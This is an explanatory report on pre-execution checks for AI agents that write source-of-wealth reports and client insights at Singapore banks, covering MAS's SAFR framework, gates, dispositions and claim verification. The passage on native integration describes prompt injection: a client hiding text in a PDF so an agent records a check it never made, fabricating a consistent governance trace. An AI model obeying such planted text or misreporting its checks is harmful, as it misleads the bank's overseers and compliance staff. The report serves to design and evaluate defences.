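# Pre-execution safety checks for AI agents that review documents and generate financial assessments

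## What these agents produce and where a check can stand

Banks and advisory firms use AI agents to read clients' documents, write financial assessments from them and draft suggestions about clients' money. A pre-execution check examines an agent's proposed output or action and can stop it before it takes effect. An output takes effect when a person or another system files it, sends it, writes it to a client record or relies on it in a decision.

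People who design and regulate these systems disagree about what the check should be. Some favour software rules that decide whether the agent may proceed. Others would test the figures and statements in the output against the source documents, and others want an accountable person to approve it. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether automated checks detect wrong assessments, whether human reviewers do, and when a remark about a client's finances becomes a recommendation that must by law suit that client.

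### Agents and their outputs

Generative AI produces text or other content in response to a prompt, and a person usually decides what happens next. An agent plans intermediate steps toward an objective, selects tools and starts actions without continuous human direction. The Business Times' *The rise of the ‘digital colleague’?* makes roughly this distinction and credits it to IBM and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator.

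Most such agents are built around a large language model, a program that generates text from patterns learned in very large amounts of writing. *Model Risk Management for Agentic AI* lists the other parts as standing instructions, tools, memory, guardrails and the software that coordinates them. Any of these parts can introduce a mistake. The tool that extracts numbers from a PDF may misread one, or the language model may attach a correct number to the wrong person, and the finished paragraph will read equally well in both cases.

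These agents produce structured assessments, which are reports with fixed fields filled in from documents, and personalised insights, which are statements or suggestions about one client's finances, drafted for the client or the adviser. OCBC's *Driving customer centricity through AI, Digital and Data* describes the Singapore bank's tools for both. One writes financial and industry analysis for credit assessments, and the bank claims it saves up to 30% of preparation time. The other, HOLMES AI, supplies tailored investment insights to relationship managers, the staff who look after wealthy clients.

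Some insights go directly to clients. In July 2026 OCBC introduced OCBC WoW, an app in which two avatars give customers personalised market news and investment ideas. Computer Weekly's *OCBC rolls out AI avatars for wealth management* reports that 50 invited customers were testing it.

Chris Robinson, chief technology officer of the financial services firm IQ-EQ, told The Business Times that extracting information from documents carries very different risks from making recommendations to clients. This is true of each agent used by itself, but less so when the recommending agent takes its facts from the extracting one.

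### A source-of-wealth report from start to finish

A source-of-wealth report is a bank's written account of how a client became wealthy, which the bank needs for its anti-money-laundering checks. A list of what the client owns is not enough. *Best Practices on Source of Wealth Due Diligence* (2025), guidance from ACIP, a Singapore industry partnership against money laundering, defines source of wealth as the origin of the client's entire body of wealth. The guidance covers private-bank customers generally, not only those who look suspicious.

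Relationship managers at Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private banking arm, used to read hundreds of pages per client and write these reports themselves. In August 2024 the bank began a trial of a tool that writes them automatically, and in October 2025 it announced the finished version, the Source of Wealth Assistant. Bank of Singapore (2025) outlines the tool, and *Accelerating compliance transformation with Generative AI* (Bank of Singapore, 2025) describes the trial version in detail.

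At intake, the relationship manager collects and uploads the documents, which typically include financial statements, tax notices, property valuations, corporate filings and payslips. Some PDFs contain text that software can read directly, while others are only images of pages. The trial system had trouble reading the images until the team added a model that interprets them, and poor scans still led to partial or inaccurate readings.

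**Extraction.** The software classifies the documents, extracts the facts and puts them into a common format. Company accounts gave it trouble because they follow different standards and layouts. The figures at risk included revenue, net profit, dividends and shareholder equity, which are needed to explain a business owner's wealth.

The tool cross-checks the client's declarations against salary and company revenue benchmarks, using data from Bank of Singapore and OCBC. It also looks for gaps and prompts follow-up questions. A benchmark can show that the client's story is plausible, but ACIP warns banks not to mistake it for corroboration, which is independent evidence that the story is true. Banks first have to establish the client's connection to the company or employer.

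**Drafting.** A language model groups the information by source of wealth and writes the narrative. In the trial, a second agent, the Proofreader, then checked the draft's facts and whether key statements had proper citations. The October announcement does not mention the Proofreader, so it is unclear whether the finished tool kept it in that form.

**Release.** The relationship manager reviews and refines the draft, then submits it to internal review teams, who assess it as part of OCBC's anti-money-laundering controls. The bank states that relationship managers and compliance teams remain responsible for judgement and final approval.

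The bank's best-known claim is that writing a report now takes one hour instead of ten days, but its figures have varied. The trial cut drafting time by 20% to 50%. Three months after publishing that result, Bank of Singapore announced the fall from ten days to one hour, which would be a cut of almost 99% at eight working hours a day. OCBC elsewhere describes tasks that took "up to 10 days", but by July 2026 the group was calling ten days the average. The tool may well have improved greatly between trial and launch, or the two measurements may cover different amounts of work. None of these statements specifies whether the hour includes the manager's review. The bank also claims substantially better accuracy but published no error rate with that claim.

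The trial did establish that errors occur. Drafts of straightforward cases identified the main wealth events and needed small corrections, while drafts of complex cases missed subtleties. Both simple and complex cases contained hallucinations, meaning content with no basis in the source. Bank of Singapore reports that human reviewers caught such errors and fed them back into training. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can tell from the errors reviewers caught how many they missed.

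The Straits Times' *Human review remains critical in processes* (2025) reports that OCBC also has a centralised guardrail system above the individual tools, which monitors the accuracy and consistency of all its generative and agentic models, including for hallucinations. It is unclear from this description whether the system holds back a bad draft or only detects a pattern of bad drafts afterwards.

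### HELIOS and the agent that checks other agents

On 29 July 2026 OCBC presented HELIOS, a larger platform that does much of the investigation before the relationship manager approaches a prospective client. Banks usually start screening after the manager has submitted the source-of-wealth information. According to OCBC (2026), HELIOS gives the manager the person's key data and credit risk profile in advance and marks what is missing.

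The design has five agents. The Asian Banker's *How is OCBC using agentic AI to cut private banking onboarding times?* lists the four in use: one researches prospective customers, one makes onboarding recommendations, one finds business leads, and one checks the others' work. The checks look for inaccurate information, unreliable sources and possible hallucinations before the work enters the review process. The fifth, still in development, will help monitor customers after they have joined.

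HELIOS can go wrong in more ways than a tool that reads only what a manager has uploaded, because it also searches for information in several languages, including Chinese, Thai, Japanese and Arabic. OCBC says it can gather at least 70% of what the bank needs before the first meeting. Jan Ondrus, a professor of information systems at ESSEC Business School, warned in The Straits Times' *Singapore banks using AI to vet private banking clients, speed up onboarding* that the technology can confuse people with similar names or draw wrong conclusions from fragments. He added that the wealthiest clients are often the least visible online, and that the real test is whether the system treats missing information as a warning or as a sign that all is well.

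OCBC's own example shows how work is meant to be divided between HELIOS and human reviewers. A prospective customer had a past drug-related offence and a prison term, and at first seemed to fall outside the bank's risk appetite. HELIOS found that the person had since founded a pharmaceutical company and done charitable work. According to The Asian Banker, the system gave this context to human reviewers and left the decision to them.

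The headline figure for HELIOS, also from OCBC, is account opening in 15 business days, against an industry median of about six weeks. Tan (2026), in *OCBC to use agentic AI to cut wealth onboarding time*, puts the bank's current average at more than 30 days. The Straits Times reports the 15 days as a median that the bank has already reached, but in OCBC's announcement Loretta Yuen, its head of legal and compliance, spoke of "targeting" it. The base is also small. *OCBC seeks to accelerate wealth client onboarding with agentic AI* (2026), in The Standard, reports that roughly 50 clients have been fully onboarded through the platform and that about a quarter of the relationship managers use it. These figures cover speed and take-up, but none measures how often the checking agent lets a wrong statement through.

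### How an assessment does harm without moving money

A payment takes effect when the money leaves the account, but the moment an assessment takes effect is less obvious. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR, a framework MAS published in July 2026 for checking agents' actions before execution, is aimed at agents that act on their own, not those that only produce recommendations for human review. An agent that writes reports can look safe compared with one that acts on its own.

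The agent that writes the report moves no money itself, so the risk lies in how people and systems use the report. For a higher-risk customer, the bank establishes the source of wealth and then seeks senior management's approval to take the customer on. ACIP adds that the same information guides later monitoring of the customer's transactions. If the report overstates how much money the customer made legitimately, the bank will find later transfers less surprising than it should, and nobody may notice the error for years.

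Singapore's regulator has punished failures of this kind in cases that did not involve AI. Clifford Chance's *Significant AML Developments in Singapore* (2025) reports penalties of S$27.45 million on nine financial institutions for their involvement in a 2023 money-laundering case with more than S$3 billion in assets. The shortcomings included failures to trace customers' sources of wealth, weak risk assessments and poor monitoring of suspicious transactions, so bad wealth reports explain only part of the total. The sanctions on individuals show the link to later decisions more clearly. NYU's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Imposes Financial Penalties Prohibition Orders and Reprimands* (2025) describes failures to detect or adequately assess deficiencies in source-of-wealth evidence when approving higher-risk customers.

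This is why the definition of "take effect" includes reliance. A draft on a manager's screen has not taken effect if nobody has acted on it. But if the manager quotes a figure from it to a colleague who is deciding on a loan, or a second agent uses that figure as an input, the figure has taken effect, whatever the status of the file.

### Before deployment, before release and afterwards

Banks also examine their agents when no particular client's report is pending, and these examinations are easy to mistake for pre-execution checks.

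Teams test a system before deployment to decide whether it is good enough to use. In the Bank of Singapore trial, reviewers judged outputs for accuracy, completeness, relevance, explainability and industry benchmarking, and the team refined the model over several rounds. A steering committee set the conditions for moving from trial to wider use. The regulator can take part at this stage. According to Starling Insights' *Singapore Takes Collaborative Approach to AI* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, Kelvin Chiang of Bank of Singapore took his team to MAS before the rollout of five new agentic models and explained how staff would respond to a hallucination.

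Good test results indicate how reliable a system's reports usually are, but not whether it has misread the accounts a manager uploaded this morning. Wang, Singhal and colleagues make the general point in *MI9* that agents in operation behave in ways that governance before deployment cannot fully anticipate.

Monitoring afterwards comes too late to change a decision that somebody has already made. Bank of Singapore uses feedback from managers and reviewers to improve the model, which may prevent errors for later clients. The fifth HELIOS agent will watch for changes in customers' activity and risk, but it is not meant to audit the other agents' reports.

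A system can also limit the sources an agent may use. The guardrails in OCBC WoW restrict its recommendations to the bank's own research, and The Asset's *OCBC debuts AI-powered mobile wealth platform* describes guardrails that apply before the agents generate their analyses. Such a limit can keep out unreliable material from the internet, but it does not check the result, so an agent can still combine approved research with a wrong figure for the client's wealth.

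A pre-execution check examines one output and can stop it. The Proofreader, the manager's review and the internal reviewers' assessment all qualify, provided that each can hold a report back. The trial team also discussed an earlier check, a page on which managers would verify the extracted data and correct any misread number before it was used in the narrative. This would take little effort, but it could not catch the language model later misusing a correct number. A check after drafting can cover the whole argument, but by then a single wrong figure may appear in several paragraphs.

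Time limits how much checking a bank can do. In May 2026 Singapore's private banking industry committed to opening most accounts within one month, a target it is to reach by the end of the year. On the same day, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes circular on risk-proportionate source of wealth establishment* (2026), MAS told institutions to concentrate on wealth that is material or higher-risk and to avoid corroborating every item. An error in a minor holding may then pass without much consequence, but the sale of a client's company is among the most material items.

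### An invented case: the S$12 million sale

Suppose a client and two partners founded a company and sold it for S$12 million. The client owned 40% of the shares and so received S$4.8 million (0.40 × S$12 million) before tax and fees. The relationship manager uploads the sale agreement, which states the price of the whole company, and a share register, which shows the client's 40%.

The first agent correctly reads the S$12 million figure in the agreement, then writes in the source-of-wealth report that the client received S$12 million from the sale. A second agent, which drafts insights for the adviser, takes the figure from the report and writes that the client has S$12 million to invest.

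| | In the documents | In the agents' outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the whole company | S$12 million | S$12 million |
| Client's share | 40% | Not applied |
| Client's proceeds | S$4.8 million | S$12 million |
| Money the client has to invest | Not stated | S$12 million |

The case is invented, but the kind of document is ordinary. One of ACIP's case studies concerns a customer who reportedly sold a 30% stake in a business for $30 million, with a sale and purchase agreement as independent support. The sum in that case study is the price of the stake, whereas in the invented case it is the price of the whole company, which the agent has mistaken for the price of the stake.

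The S$12 million is in the sale agreement, and the sale took place, so neither agent made up a number. But the statement that all of it went to this client is wrong. It overstates the client's proceeds by S$7.2 million, making them two and a half times the actual amount. The insight also wrongly presents money from a past sale as money the client can invest today. The client may have bought a house with it.

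The two outputs can cause different harms. If S$6 million from an unexplained source later reaches the client's account, the transfer may look unremarkable compared with recorded sale proceeds of S$12 million, but it ought to be questioned if the recorded figure is S$4.8 million. The insight could lead an adviser to propose investments larger than the client can afford.

A check that lets either output through produces a false pass. If the first agent had correctly written S$4.8 million, stopping or escalating the report would have been a false alarm. The first chance to catch the error is before the source-of-wealth report goes on file. After that, a check that compares the insight only with the client record will find S$12 million in both.

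## The case for software rules that decide before each action

In the invented case, the report with the S$12 million error is filed because nothing checks it after the agent's last step. One remedy is a gate, which is software that checks every proposed action against written rules before the action runs. The gate then allows the action, blocks it, or escalates it to a person for a decision.

The main argument for gates is that agents act faster than people can approve their actions. If an agent drafts 600 client insights in a morning and a reviewer needs five minutes for each, reading them all would take 50 hours. Either the reviewers skim or most of the insights arrive too late to use. SAFR, the framework that MAS published in July 2026, starts from this problem. Akka, a software company that builds SAFR into its platform, quotes the framework's claim that the volume and speed of agents'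 decisions make traditional oversight of each action "operationally impossible".

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), a global standard setter for finance, shares this concern. In a draft report covered by Reuters in *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), it warned that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed" and that staff may not notice or intervene in time. Reuters also cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 29% of financial-sector respondents were piloting agents and another 23% had moved beyond pilots.

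Speed is a stronger reason to use software rules for some agents than for others. Opening a private-bank account still takes weeks, so a reviewer has time to read a source-of-wealth report. But a customer who asks an avatar in OCBC WoW for investment ideas will not wait for an adviser to approve the answer. Handovers between agents are also fast. In the invented case, the second agent can pick up the S$12 million figure before anyone has opened the first agent's report.

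Gates would have advantages even if agents were slow. A compliance team can read a rule before it goes live, test it on last year's reports and count how many it would have stopped. The rule then applies the same way to every report. A gate outside the agent also stays in force when the agent goes wrong. Andres Rodriguez (2026), co-founder of ValidMind, which sells AI controls to financial institutions, argues that a platform that both runs and governs an agent is "grading its own work".

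Rules can also save people's attention for the cases that need it. Singh (2026), in *Singapore's Rulebook for Agentic Finance*, calls an agent whose every action needs a human co-signature "a very expensive keystroke assistant". Singh runs an AI advisory firm and ValidMind sells a gate, so neither is neutral. But the FSB has nothing to sell, and its draft also proposes limits on what agents may do, together with human approval for high-risk actions such as transactions above a set amount. In practice, the case for rules is mostly that they let software determine which actions need a person's approval.

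### SAFR and its legal status

SAFR stands for Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. "Runtime" is when an agent is at work, rather than being tested before deployment. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, reports that eight industry members wrote the white paper with MAS, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa. The article promotes Treblle, which sells software traffic monitoring, but it also describes the framework in detail.

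According to Boksic, SAFR's background section describes three gaps in existing controls. Banks check models before deployment and auditors check records afterwards, but nobody checks at the moment of action. Systems request human help by email or dashboard flag, with no deadline or audit record. Institutions have built their guardrails separately, so one bank's guardrails do not work with another's.

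SAFR builds on the AI Risk Management toolkit from Project MindForge, an industry project under MAS, by addressing AI risk at the point where an agent acts. Singh reports that the toolkit dates from March 2026 and that 24 institutions wrote its handbook, including Singapore's three large banks, DBS, OCBC and UOB.

The white paper disclaims any regulatory force. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisory expectations, and that it does not anticipate what future guidance will require. Singh contradicts the disclaimer by describing the paper's contents as supervisory expectations, though Singh's prediction that examiners will test banks against them may come true.

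MAS is preparing its actual expectations separately. *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) announced proposed guidelines for all financial institutions, with comments due by 31 January 2026. The proposal covers AI agents and includes human oversight, testing and monitoring in proportion to the risk. The announcement does not mention a check that must pass before every action.

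### The four components

An agent under SAFR submits each proposed action in a governance envelope. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the envelope as one structured record of the intended action, the reason for it and the supporting evidence. According to Boksic, the envelope's Action field gives the type, scope and parameters of the action, and its Action Trace field lists the tools the agent used, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed.

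For a source-of-wealth report, the Action field might contain "file report" and the client's number. The trace would list the sale agreement and the share register. Such a trace may reassure a reviewer even if the agent opened the share register but ignored the 40% figure in it.

Agent identity is the first component. The gate matches the proposed action to a registered agent and verifies that agent's registry entry before any other evaluation. This should keep an unregistered program from writing to client records. But Boksic points out that a registry doesn't help if two agents look identical in the logs, or if an agent looks like a developer testing the same connection. The identity check also doesn't test accuracy, so it would pass the agent that writes S$12 million, because the bank registered that agent to write these reports.

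The next part is the controls repository, the bank's rulebook, which draws its rules from company policy, regulation, product terms and mandates. A mandate sets out in writing what an agent may do, for whom and with which data. An insight agent's mandate might let it draft for advisers but not contact clients, and read only the records of one adviser's clients. In comments to the FSB, JPMorgan Chase says it is adopting similar practices, including least-privilege access, which limits an agent's access to what its task requires. JPMorgan Chase helped write SAFR, so its comments are not independent support for the framework.

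According to Boksic, SAFR divides these controls into generic and AI-specific ones. Generic controls, such as authorisation checks and exposure limits, are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same answer. AI-specific controls cover the quality of the evidence and the integrity of the envelope, and they often produce a probability instead of a yes or no. A bank could add claim verification to the AI-specific controls, testing each statement against its source and its calculation. Adopting SAFR's gate therefore doesn't settle the dispute about content.

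The disposition engine applies the controls by checking each in-scope action against the relevant rules. It then produces a disposition, which is the gate's decision to deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe the action. For agents that write, the bank's choice of which actions are in scope matters a great deal. If filing a report counts as an action but passing a figure to another agent does not, the S$12 million can enter the draft insight without the gate checking it.

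Boksic lists five factors that calibrate the engine: reversibility, financial materiality, severity of customer impact, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. To score a written assessment on these factors, a bank needs to consider what people will do with it. Correcting the S$12 million report later does not reverse a decision to accept a client, and a S$7.2 million overstatement is material even though filing the report moves no money. A bank that thinks of actions as payments could easily misjudge the assessment, because staff can amend the file later, the client feels no immediate effect, and the report looks like hundreds before it. Only regulatory sensitivity would then clearly favour caution.

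The audit log records every governance decision. It is append-only, so the system can add entries but not change old ones, and tamper-evident, so any alteration leaves a detectable trace. Each entry holds the envelope as the agent submitted it, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time each stage took. Boksic quotes SAFR's requirement that the log be independent of anyone with an interest in how people later describe events, which rules out a log the agent writes about itself.

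A good log would help a bank clean up after the invented error. Staff could search for every later action whose trace includes the faulty report to find the insight that repeated the figure. They could also see that no rule had compared the proceeds with the client's share. But the log would help only after somebody noticed the error, because the entry for the faulty report would look like the entry for a correct one.

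### The four dispositions in an advisory firm

*Deny* blocks the action. If an insight agent with a mandate to draft for advisers tries to email a draft to a client, the gate blocks the email without anyone having to judge the draft's quality. The bank could also prevent this by giving the agent no email tool. IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator, recommends such limits on tools and external systems at the planning stage. A gate is more useful where the agent needs a tool for some clients or purposes but not for others.

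*Escalate* sends the action to a person. For example, if an agent drafts a suggestion that a client move half of her savings into one fund, a rule on concentrated investments would send the draft and its envelope to a supervisor. The supervisor would see the proposal and its evidence in the same format every time. This improves on an email alert, though the supervisor may still decide badly.

*Auto-execute* lets the action run without human involvement. For example, an agent could add the bank's published market commentary to an adviser's next-day briefing. The text comes from approved research and contains nothing about any client, so a reviewer would have little to do.

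*Observe* also lets the action run, but the gate flags it for monitoring. For example, an agent might send an adviser a type of note it has not written before, saying that a client's cash balance has doubled. The adviser receives the note at once, and a monitoring team looks at it later.

Observe is the least suitable of these dispositions for an assessment that people will rely on. It gives a bank useful data about a new type of output but does not block any output. If the balance doubled only because the agent counted one account twice, the adviser may call the client before the monitoring team opens the note. A bank could still use observe safely during a trial if it keeps the outputs away from advisers and client records.

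### A declared record or an intercepted call

Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install the framework. With native integration, the agent produces a governance record before each proposed action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the requests that an existing agent sends to other programs through application programming interfaces (APIs).

Native integration gives the gate information that a bare request to save a file lacks, because the agent can declare why it wants to file a report and which documents support it. But the gate then depends on the agent's own account, which may omit an action or describe it wrongly. Boksic relays SAFR's own warning that an attacker who injects instructions into an agent could make it fabricate an internally consistent trace.

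When an agent reads clients' documents, a dishonest client could hide text in a PDF instructing the agent to record a check it never made. The resulting envelope would have every field filled and no contradictions.

A gateway handles the actual request, so it does not rely on the agent's description of it. The bank can also add one without rebuilding the agents it already uses. ValidMind's Atryum, an open-source gate released in June 2026, works this way, although ValidMind does not present it as an implementation of SAFR. Atryum intercepts and pauses each tool call an agent makes, checks it against policy, sends it to a person where necessary and records the decision.

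A gateway can miss anything that does not pass through it. If a manager repeats a figure from an on-screen draft to a colleague, there is no outbound call to check. A gateway can also miss forgotten connections. Boksic reports that 17% of the endpoints (addresses at which programs accept requests) in Treblle's data were live but received no legitimate traffic. The figure comes from a vendor's own dataset and is not specific to banks, but it shows why a bank needs a full inventory of its endpoints before it assumes that all traffic passes through the gateway.

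A bank can install both and compare the agent's declaration with the record of its traffic, as Boksic suggests. The comparison would expose an agent that declares that it opened the share register but never requested it. It would not expose the S$12 million error, because the same figure appears in the declaration, the intercepted report and the sale agreement.

### Reported uses and later phases

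According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), industry members have applied SAFR to payments and treasury operations, wealth management and advisory work, and client engagement. SAFR mainly targets agents that act on their own, but two of these uses involve agents that write.

In wealth management, agents review documents and generate structured assessments within "narrowly scoped task boundaries". In client engagement, they generate insights and draft materials within "approved content boundaries". Neither Rahmat Lim & Partners nor Rajah & Tann Asia explains where these boundaries lie, such as whether an agent may calculate a client's proceeds or only copy figures from documents.

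Fintech News Singapore lists examples from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife, but does not match them to uses. A Chinese-language Business Times report, *新加坡金融管理局 (金管局) 携手金融业者为人工智能代理制定安全保障措施*, adds that the case studies cover corporate banking, wealth management and insurance. OCBC and Bank of Singapore are probably the firms in the wealth management example, because it involves document review that closely resembles the work of Bank of Singapore's Source of Wealth Assistant. Manulife, an insurer, may be the client-engagement example, but this is a guess.

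Both law firms repeat MAS's claims that the wealth-management use supports faster and more consistent compliance review and that the other use helps staff engage clients more productively, but neither firm gives a measurement. Bank of Singapore's cut in writing time from ten days to one hour does not show whether the gate works, and the bank announced it about nine months before SAFR appeared. More consistent review would not show this either, since a bank can make the same mistake consistently. Evidence for the gate would have to include how many wrong reports it stopped, how many it let through and how many correct ones it held up.

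MAS has continued the project since July. Tan (2026), in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*, reported on 9 October that MAS had released an open-source reference implementation, or sample code showing how to build the framework. MAS released it through the new Future of Finance Institute. The institute also plans to add guides for deploying agents to the AI Risk Management toolkit, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS establishes Future of Finance Institute to scale financial innovation* (2026).

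On 19 November 2026 the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, announced a new phase of SAFR, which includes a common protocol called "Know Your Agent". The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* reports that the protocol will show a bank whom an agent represents, what authority and mandate it has, and how reliable it is. It covers customers' agents that approach a bank from outside. MAS will also set up a sandbox, a controlled setting for experiments. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* lists corporate treasury and payments as its first two uses. This work extends the identity and mandate parts of SAFR. A bank already knows the identity of its own report-writing agent, so the new phase does little for the accuracy of that agent's reports.

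### A rule set for the S$12 million report

How a gate would treat the invented report depends on the bank's rules. A bank might start with rules like the first five below, and the last is an addition.

| Rule | What the gate finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has registered this agent for source-of-wealth reports | Valid registry entry | Pass |
| The client falls within the agent's mandate | Client assigned to this agent | Pass |
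| The report uses a permitted template | Current version | Pass |
| Every required field has an entry | Company, date, buyer and amount all present | Pass |
| Every amount has a supporting document | Sale agreement attached | Pass |
| *Added:* the client's proceeds equal the company's price times the client's share | S$12 million against S$4.8 million | Escalate |

Without the added rule, the gate auto-executes the filing, which is a false pass. The five original rules all work as intended, confirming that the right agent has completed the right form for the right client, with a genuine document attached. But none of them checks how much money the client received.

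A bank might add a simpler rule that escalates every sale above S$10 million, but this would catch the mistake only when the wrong figure exceeds that limit. Here, the rule would send the wrong report to a person, but not a correct report of S$4.8 million. If the company had sold for S$9 million, the same mistake would have put S$9 million in the report instead of S$3.6 million, and the gate would have let it through. Lowering the limit to S$1 million would escalate both the wrong report and the correct one, so the reviewer could not tell from the escalation that anything was wrong.

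The multiplication rule tests the relationship that the agent got wrong:

client's proceeds = client's share × price of the whole company

This requires separate template fields for all three quantities. The share must also come from the share register, and the drafting agent must not be able to overwrite it. If the agent fills in the share itself and enters 100%, the calculation is consistent (1.00 × S$12 million = S$12 million) and the gate passes the report. A blank share field must also trigger an escalation, because software that treats a blank as full ownership would repeat the agent's error.

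Even with sound inputs, the rule will produce some false alarms. Suppose the client's partners hold preference shares that entitle them to the first S$2 million of any sale, and the three owners divide the rest by their percentages. The client receives 40% of the remaining S$10 million, or S$4 million. A correct report would fail the test because the rule calculates S$4.8 million. Escalation is therefore a better response to a mismatch than denial, at least until the bank knows how often its clients' sales have such terms.

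The insight needs a different, simpler rule. The gate could require that any figure for money available to invest come from a current account balance, not a past sale. This would stop the statement that the client has S$12 million to invest, even if the earlier error had already reached the client record. It would also rightly stop an insight that gave the correct sale proceeds of S$4.8 million as money available to invest. The gate can apply this rule without any judgement about the sale, provided each figure is labelled by type.

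Approving each step by itself would not have prevented the second error either. Visual Summary's *Runtime Governance for Agentic AI* argues that controls that check only individual steps miss risks that arise from the whole sequence. In the invented case, the first agent is allowed to file reports, and the second is allowed to read client records and draft insights. Both agents stay within their mandates, but the overstated sale still leads to an overstated sum to invest.

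Both added rules are easy to write if you already know about the S$12 million error. The multiplication rule covers the sale of a company, but an inheritance divided among several heirs and a jointly owned house each need their own fields and formula. A bank can add a rule after each mistake it discovers to stop later reports from repeating it, which is an advantage over relying on reviewers' memories. But the first report with a new kind of mistake will still pass. ValidMind acknowledges a version of this limit in its product plans, saying it plans to use a language model to evaluate policy in "cases static rules can't safely decide".

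## The case for verifying the figures and claims in the assessment

A permission check can show that an agent is allowed to file a report, but not that the report is true. Advocates of claim verification would therefore check every statement and figure against its source and calculation, and hold the report back if any failed.

Testing only a few claims per report would take less work, but it would miss many errors. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 investment memos from the official filings of 30 companies. They split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each claim with the same filings. Depending on the agent, the filings contradicted 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

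This is mostly arithmetic. If each of n claims has the same independent probability p of being wrong, the probability that a memo contains at least one wrong claim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The DeepSeek agent averaged 48 claims per memo with an error rate of 1.17%. If errors were independent, about 43% of its memos would contain at least one, and 40% did. OpenAI's Codex averaged 63 claims per memo with an error rate of 1.77%, so the same calculation gives about 68%. Only 37% of Codex memos contained an error because the errors clustered, with an average of three in each faulty memo.

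Some of these errors were surely minor, since Luo and colleagues counted any contradiction of a material claim, whatever its consequences. Their software also made mistakes, though human reviewers agreed with 188 of the 200 contradictions they rechecked. But someone reading a memo can't tell which claims are wrong. In a memo on Home Depot, Codex wrote in three places that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%.

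A verifier has to check what each number refers to, as well as whether it appears in the documents. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) describes "right number, wrong account" errors, in which a figure matches a number in a company's filing but refers to the wrong entity, concept, period, unit or scope. The invented S$12 million is an error of this kind. To catch such errors, the paper's benchmark, a standard set of test questions, scores the value separately from what it refers to.

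### A certificate before anything is filed

*No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) describes how such tests could control what an agent does. In its Proposal–Certification–Execution architecture, the agent proposes an action and submits a record of the steps, evidence and calculations behind it. A separate certifier examines the record and issues a certificate, rejects the proposal or escalates it. The executor, separate software that files the report or sends the insight, acts only on proposals that have a certificate.

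This looks much like SAFR's gate and governance envelope but puts more weight on content. The example certificate for a claim drawn from a company filing has seven parts, covering permission to use the source, retrieval of the filing, the data tag, the reporting period, the units, a calculation others can repeat, and whether the claim follows from all this. Under SAFR, a bank may add such tests, whereas Liu Yanglet and colleagues normally require them for a financial claim.

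An agent may supply evidence but cannot certify its own proposal. A separate certifier, such as a verification program, a rules engine or a human reviewer, must do that. A certificate covers only the version the certifier examined. If a person approves a report and the agent then changes an amount, the approval should no longer count. Liu Yanglet and colleagues suggest tying each approval to a digital fingerprint of the exact record.

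They prove that the system executes nothing impermissible if two conditions hold: the certifier never certifies an impermissible proposal, and the executor never acts without a certificate. The proof is only a few lines long because the first condition assumes away most of the difficulty. In practice certifiers make mistakes, and the same paper offers a way to account for them:

share certified = 1 − share impermissible − share wrongly withheld + share wrongly certified

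Suppose an agent writes 100 reports, of which 10 are wrong. The certifier withholds 15 of the correct reports and passes the other 75, along with 2 of the wrong ones, so it certifies 77 reports, 2 of them false passes. A certifier that withheld all 100 would have no false passes, but it would be useless. When a vendor claims that its certifier lets no errors through, a bank should ask how many correct reports it withholds.

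The architecture has six levels of scrutiny because certifying everything to the same standard would take a lot of resources. An action with no outside effect needs only a log entry. A claim shown to a client needs evidence and a source, and a regulated or irreversible action also needs checks of authority, policy and risk. A source-of-wealth report probably belongs with the regulated actions, because the bank relies on it when deciding whether to accept a client.

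Liu Yanglet and colleagues did not test any of this experimentally. They also acknowledge that a badly designed policy can certify harmful behaviour. For example, a policy with only the first five rules for the gate would certify the S$12 million report.

### The requirements that FinVerify tests

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, built a verifier for financial claims with this architecture in mind. The verifier judges claims but does not control whether an agent can act on them. They began with errors that agents had already made, using a dataset from Snorkel, an AI data company. The dataset contains 357 agent answers to multi-step questions about company finances, 190 of them labeled wrong.

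When asked how Walmart's domestic and international operations had performed, an agent queried the table for total income before tax instead of the one for income from continuing operations. It reported that income outside the United States had fallen 8.9%, when it had risen 65.6%. Repeating the agent's calculation would not have revealed that it had used the wrong table. Guan and colleagues give this as an example of an agent's error but do not claim that FinVerify caught it.

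Other agents had the right information but misused it. One measured the importance of a Caterpillar segment by dividing its revenue by the company's total revenue, which gave 19.1%. It should have divided by the revenue of all reportable segments, which gives 17.5%. The agent had retrieved both revenue figures. Another correctly calculated a change in Citibank's pension expense as −27 + 21 = −6, then reported a $6 million increase.

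Guan and colleagues sorted the 190 errors into five categories and built a set of checks for each.

| Requirement | What went wrong | Evidence that settles it | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal integrity | Wrong, outdated or not yet available period | Filing dates | 3 (1.6%) |
| Source fidelity | Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | Cited documents and filed data | 145 (76.3%) |
| Comparability | Mismatched entities, units, metrics or accounting bases | Recorded periods, units and entities | 8 (4.2%) |
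| Accounting integrity | Wrong arithmetic, sign or accounting relationship | Recalculation and the company's declared sums | 2 (1.1%) |
| Financial-model fidelity | Wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation | Standard definitions of financial metrics | 32 (16.8%) |

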